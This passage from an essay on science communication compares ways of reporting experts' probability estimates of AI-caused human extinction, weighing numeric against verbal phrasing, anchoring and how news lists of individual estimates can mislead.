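> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill every human by September 2036. This is his personal judgement, and he didn't make it conditional on what governments do. Other experts' estimates vary widely. In a 2024 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with no deadline. A quarter of them said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. Nobody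 can check these figures against past cases, because nothing like this has happened before.

The third does without numbers:

> Some of the people who build AI think there is a serious chance that it will kill everyone within about ten years. Other experts think this is very unlikely. They are all relying on judgement, because nothing like this has happened before.

The single sentence is the most likely to be quoted intact. It ties the number to an outcome and a date, which would have made it harder for anyone to combine Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's deadline. But a reader could take Hubinger for a spokesman for the whole field or dismiss him as an eccentric, and the sentence wouldn't help her decide between the two.

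From the full version, she learns that he is neither, but she has to read about a hundred words and compare answers to three different questions. Some readers will remember only the 25% or only the 0.38%. The last sentence is also a caveat in words, and caveats of that kind reduced trust in the number in the experiments on unemployment. Here a loss of trust would be partly justified, because the estimates are much weaker than employment statistics. Editors will cut the paragraph from the bottom, so the first sentence has to make sense without the others.

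Making a sentence accurate can make it very hard to read. The institute mistakenly reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, then changed the wording after critics objected. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This is correct, but many readers would have to read it twice.

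The version without numbers is the easiest to read and avoids false precision. But readers can't use it to calculate an expected loss, because "a serious chance" is as vague as Paul Christiano's "meaningful risk". Someone who reacts strongly to it also can't learn later that she misjudged the size of the risk, because she never knew what size the speaker meant.

For a news story, the best compromise is probably the single sentence plus a second, such as "Other experts' estimates range from well under 1% to more than 25%." Researchers could test this by giving each version to a different group and asking people what might happen, by when, and how much experts agree. They should also change the 10% to 1% for some readers. If a version caused the same worry at both figures, it would have affected readers without conveying the size of the risk.

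### Whether to publish numbers at all

People have objected that the estimates have no reliable basis, and also that a percentage makes a guess sound like a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton has put the danger at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A newspaper that prints only the range makes him sound surer than he is, but it can avoid this by printing the remark too. Leaving out the number wouldn't help much, because "a serious danger" also sounds like a finding when a Nobel laureate says it.

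The same Axios article shows a problem with collecting famous people's estimates. It lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%. It also includes Yann LeCun, who considers extinction by AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and calls any estimate a wild guess. Each person gets about a line, so one extreme opinion takes up as much room as a survey of 1,580 researchers would. Readers may conclude that the truth is somewhere in the middle of the list, but the list depends on whom the journalist thought of. This is a good reason to present the spread of survey answers first and use individuals only as examples.

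The Covid study offers some evidence that the public wants numbers and can use them. Family doctors suspected that patients had become used to simple instructions, but only a minority of the people surveyed wanted to hear just that their risk was "low" or similar. Less numerate participants did rate the risks as higher, especially the small ones, so some people will need more help than a bare figure. People may also want numbers less when the risk is from AI. Someone who learns her risk from Covid can decide whether to visit a crowded restaurant, but after learning Hubinger's estimate she can change little except how she votes or what she campaigns for.

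Readers who have never thought about extinction might also adopt a published estimate, such as 10%, just because it was the first figure they saw. Showing that researchers' answers range from 1% or less to 25% or more should weaken this effect, though nobody has tested this. Leaving out the probability is also risky, because readers told only that AI might kill everyone will guess the probability themselves. Judging by the graduates' answers, they might guess 2% or one in 30 million.
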